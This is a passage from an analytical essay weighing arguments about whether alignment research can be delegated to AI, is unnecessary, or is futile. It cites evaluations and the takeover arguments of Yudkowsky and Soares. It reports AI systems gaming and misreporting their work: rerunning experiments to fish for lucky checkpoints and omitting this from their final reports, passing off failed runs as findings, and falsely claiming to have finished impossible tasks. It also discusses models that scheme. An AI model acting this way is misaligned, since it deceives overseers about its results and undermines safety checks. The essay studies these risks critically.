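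The evidence can't support a stronger claim, because it comes from models that alignment researchers helped to train and test. If newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of their training, that shows what developers can achieve with those researchers, but little about what would happen without them. The number of researchers that was enough in November 2025 may also be too small for stronger models. If Barak is right that alignment is improving more slowly than the stakes are rising, the gap between them would keep widening if the effort stayed at its 2025 level.

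## Arguments that leave the work to AI systems, to good values or to nobody

If alignment research has to speed up to keep pace with the models, AI systems could do much of it. OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team would build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic and continued to support the idea.

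### Leike's case for delegation

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike argues that a trustworthy AI researcher would be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence because it would work in its makers' own field at roughly their level, so they could read and check its work. He also argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, the AI researcher could too.

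Leike's evidence is that models became better behaved during 2025 and took over much of his team's work. At the start of that year, people wrote most of the team's research code by hand, and by the end Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also did most of the transcript reading and ran standard experiments mostly by itself. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's models have passed the interview in which the team asks job candidates to brainstorm research ideas.

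AI systems can improve quickly at research when they can measure their progress. Research on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one has such a measure. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it were trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers, the training method has recovered three-quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%. An AI system doing this research can try thousands of methods and keep the one that recovers the most.

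Leike admits that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard for grading the result, and made little progress. Alignment research as a whole is one of these tasks. He suggests that models could get around the problem by trying many ideas, including bad ones, and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. He also suggests that people could keep making the decisions that need good judgement, which now take up only a small part of their time.

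The small part of the work left to people would soon become most of the job. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast. Leike told Filan that AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to multiply output by 100 or 1,000. If AI systems produce 100 times as many results, people will also have far more to judge.

Leike also warns that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence, and that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved". Citing his essay as a reason to cut alignment research ignores its conclusion. The plan also depends on hard alignment work from the start, because people must make the first AI researcher trustworthy and check whether they have succeeded.

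### Errors that similar models share

An AI system doing alignment research could mislead people without meaning to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that no model is deliberately sabotaging the work. Each generation of models helps people estimate the chance that the next one is secretly pursuing its own aims. Nobody can measure this directly without giving a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as tests of honesty, and must judge how much each result shows.

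Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in some of these judgements. If developers train models to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

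The most serious problem is that the errors may all point the same way. Copies of one model share their training, and even models from different companies learn from similar data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe. Say each has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the papers are independent, their combined ratio is 2^10, or 1,024, and a reader who began at even odds should be 99.9% sure the model is safe. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, in which case all ten would be reassuring even about a dangerous model. The combined ratio then can't exceed 10, and the reader can be at most 91% sure, however many such papers the AI writes.

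An argument's weight is limited in the same way when its author may already be committed to the conclusion. Leike suggests repeating experiments, but that doesn't raise the limit if the copies repeating them share the same assumption. A reader who commented on *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another.

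Human researchers share errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. They were able to correct the error because they could keep running experiments and no single mistake was fatal. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the mistake might be the release of a dangerous model.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that delegation must fail. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI systems on research projects whose correct conclusions people already know, but which finished too recently for the systems to have learned about them. They also want better methods for combining evidence that shares assumptions. Both proposals are alignment research, and people would have to do a good deal of it before they could safely delegate the rest.

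### How well AI systems do research now

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested leading models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee. The work on every task would have needed revision or been thrown away.

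OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This mistake would be especially dangerous in alignment research, because it could make an unsafe model look harmless in a safety test.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have models review one another's research.

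Epoch's tasks are not alignment research, and its staff were grading systems that might replace them. The best score also rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable, and Epoch has already handed one kind of chart over to AI. The result is better read as a description of late 2026 than as a lasting limit.

In another Epoch test, the models' reports were more worrying than their research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved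 none.

Both models then reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would make their methods look better. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. This is like the earlier case of ten attempts and one published success, except that a single AI researcher made all the attempts. Epoch's staff found out by reading the full record, and could not have known from the final reports alone.

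METR has also tested models' judgement, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is a central part of alignment research, so this evidence is more directly relevant to Leike's plan than Epoch's graphics are.

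### The discount for delegation

Leike's employer has a direct interest in his argument, so it seems fair to set b at 0.2, which is within the range from the drug trials. In the earlier example, that value left a reader at 37% instead of 50%. His admission that the team made little progress on fuzzy tasks needs almost no discount, because neither he nor Anthropic gains from it.

The argument for delegation also needs a discount because the AI researcher would write the reassuring reports itself. Developers can measure how often an AI falsely claims success. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. If an AI researcher claimed success on every safety problem it had solved and on 29% of those it hadn't, it would be about 3.4 times as likely to claim success when it had solved a problem as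 when it hadn't. Its claim would raise a reader's estimate that the problem was solved from 20% to 46%. False claims may be more common on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones, but alignment problems may also turn out to be very hard.

Outsiders can check some of this by giving released models research problems with known answers. It is harder for them to check whether alignment research will keep up with the rest of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR thinks most of Anthropic's recent speed-up is probably due to AI doing the research. Faster AI research brings an AI alignment researcher closer, but it also leaves people less time to check that researcher's work.

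Leike argued in 2023 that automation would help alignment more than work on making models more capable, because fewer people work on alignment. Whether it does depends on how companies divide the AI labour. Suppose a company has 100 alignment researchers and 2,000 people making its models more capable. If AI adds the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to each group, the totals are 10,100 and 12,000, and alignment has nearly caught up. If AI instead makes everyone ten times as productive, the totals are 1,000 and 20,000, and the alignment group is still one-twentieth the size of the other. The check on computing power that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have helped readers tell which case is closer to the truth.

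### Whether intelligence brings good values

Delegation would be much safer if any sufficiently intelligent system could see what is good and would then do it. MIRI's founders once believed something like this. The argument has two premises:

1. There are moral truths that a good enough reasoner can find.
2. A reasoner who finds them will be moved to act on them.

The philosopher Michael Smith defended versions of both in *The Moral Problem* (1994), a book about people. Smith holds that what is right depends on what we would all want if we were fully rational. He expects people who reasoned well enough to come to want the same things, though he accepts that only further moral argument could confirm this. He also thinks that someone who judges an act to be right but feels no inclination to do it is irrational. If Smith is correct, and his account applies to machines, a fully rational machine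 would want to do what is right.

Nick Bostrom defends the opposing view in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A machine with this skill could use it to make as many paperclips as possible. Learning that people think this is wrong would help the machine predict what they will do, but it might have no desire to do what people think is right.

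Bostrom also has a reply for readers who agree with Smith. Even if full rationality includes caring about what is right, a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational in that sense, and it would be just as dangerous. This reply seems to me decisive against relying on good values to appear by themselves, since companies train and test their models mostly for skill at tasks. But the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence and bad goals can go together, and it doesn't cover how often they will. It is therefore compatible with the claim that training on human writing makes good values likely, which needs neither of Smith's premises.

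*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared ethics professors with other professors and provides some evidence on the second premise. About 60% of the ethicists said it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with about 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and they behaved no better on most of the other measures. Claude Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between judgement and action in its simulated attacks.

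A defender can answer that neither professors nor present models reason well enough to count. If so, nobody can test the premise before building the system that people are worried about. Nobody has a test for the first premise either. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral facts, and respondents split about evenly on whether moral judgements necessarily motivate. A reader who took 62% and 50% as rough probabilities and treated the premises as independent would put the chance that both are true at 31%. To reach the 90% confidence in both that the funder in the earlier example would need, a reader would have to be about 95% confident in each.

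Even a machine that found the moral truth and acted on it might not do what people hope. Suppose every mind's happiness counts equally, and a power station could support more happiness in digital minds than in human ones. The machine might then divert the power from people to digital minds. It would also not be aligned in the sense of doing what its developers intend.

The view mostly suits people who want to build AI fast. An executive who relied on it should get the same b as any other author with money at stake. Smith needs almost no discount, because he was writing about human ethics in 1994 and had nothing to gain from faster AI. But removing the discount hardly helps the argument, because its premises are weak.

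### Whether the research is futile

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that technical work can't make superintelligence safe in time, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building it.

They argue that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as intended, without understanding what most of the numbers do. The model may end up with a different goal that only happened to produce that behaviour during training. They compare this to evolution. People who liked sweet, energy-rich food left more descendants, and those descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. In their view, a superintelligence with its own goals would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it from taking them.

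The argument then depends on there being only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't repair a space probe once it is out of reach. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first superintelligence will be like this, because a method that worked on weaker systems will have to work on one powerful enough to take over. They think the field is too immature to succeed. They want governments to monitor even small collections of advanced chips, perhaps as few as eight of the best from 2024.

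Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, accepted part of this in a 2022 reply to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. He agreed that people have to succeed on the first attempt that matters, but thought they could learn something useful from experiments and failures before then. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Researchers can practise on weaker systems only if those systems fail in the same important ways as stronger ones.

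The argument also has to show more than that research will probably fail. In the earlier funding example, work that was certainly needed paid for itself by averting just 0.1% of the loss. So even someone who gives research only a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe should fund it, unless the money would do more good elsewhere or the research does harm. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that campaigning for a halt might be a better use of the money, and that research might reassure companies enough to build something they would otherwise have feared to build. These claims are reasonable, but they are about politics, and the book's account of how training works can't settle them.

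A halt would also give researchers more time. If alignment is impossible in five years but possible in fifty, then research is worth doing and is a reason to halt. The futility argument therefore makes technical work unnecessary only until a halt begins.

AI companies have good reason to dislike this conclusion, since a halt would end their main business. So a conclusion can make alignment research pointless without being convenient for the people who would otherwise have to pay for it. But this one can become convenient if a company accepts only half of it, agreeing that alignment research can't work but still building more capable models. The company would then save the cost of the research and keep its main business.

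The full conclusion suits campaigners for a halt, including MIRI, where Soares is president. Their b should be about the same as Leike's, because in both cases an organisation's plans depend on people accepting the argument. MIRI's admission that its own research failed needs less discounting, but it is much weaker evidence about other people's methods than about MIRI's.

Readers can check the early steps of the argument. Models do sometimes learn behaviour that nobody wanted, and developers can't fully explain why. The argument then concludes that every possible research programme will fail, which is as general as the claim that no attack would ever break SIKE. One working method would refute that conclusion, but people could not be sure that a method worked until they had relied on it.

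### Too early to matter

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison combined two claims, that dangerous systems were far off and that researchers had nothing useful to study yet. The second has been refuted, because researchers now find deception and unauthorised attacks in models that companies have built. The first is still open for superintelligence, and LeCun continues to defend it. It suits companies that want to avoid regulation, so an author with money at stake deserves the usual discount. But motives matter less here than in the other arguments, because readers can compare forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Both the specialists and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated that progress. A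 funder also has to allow for the time it takes to rebuild a field, as the malaria campaign showed. If alignment research would take ten years to rebuild, it is too early only if dangerous systems are more than ten years away. That is harder to rely on given METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.
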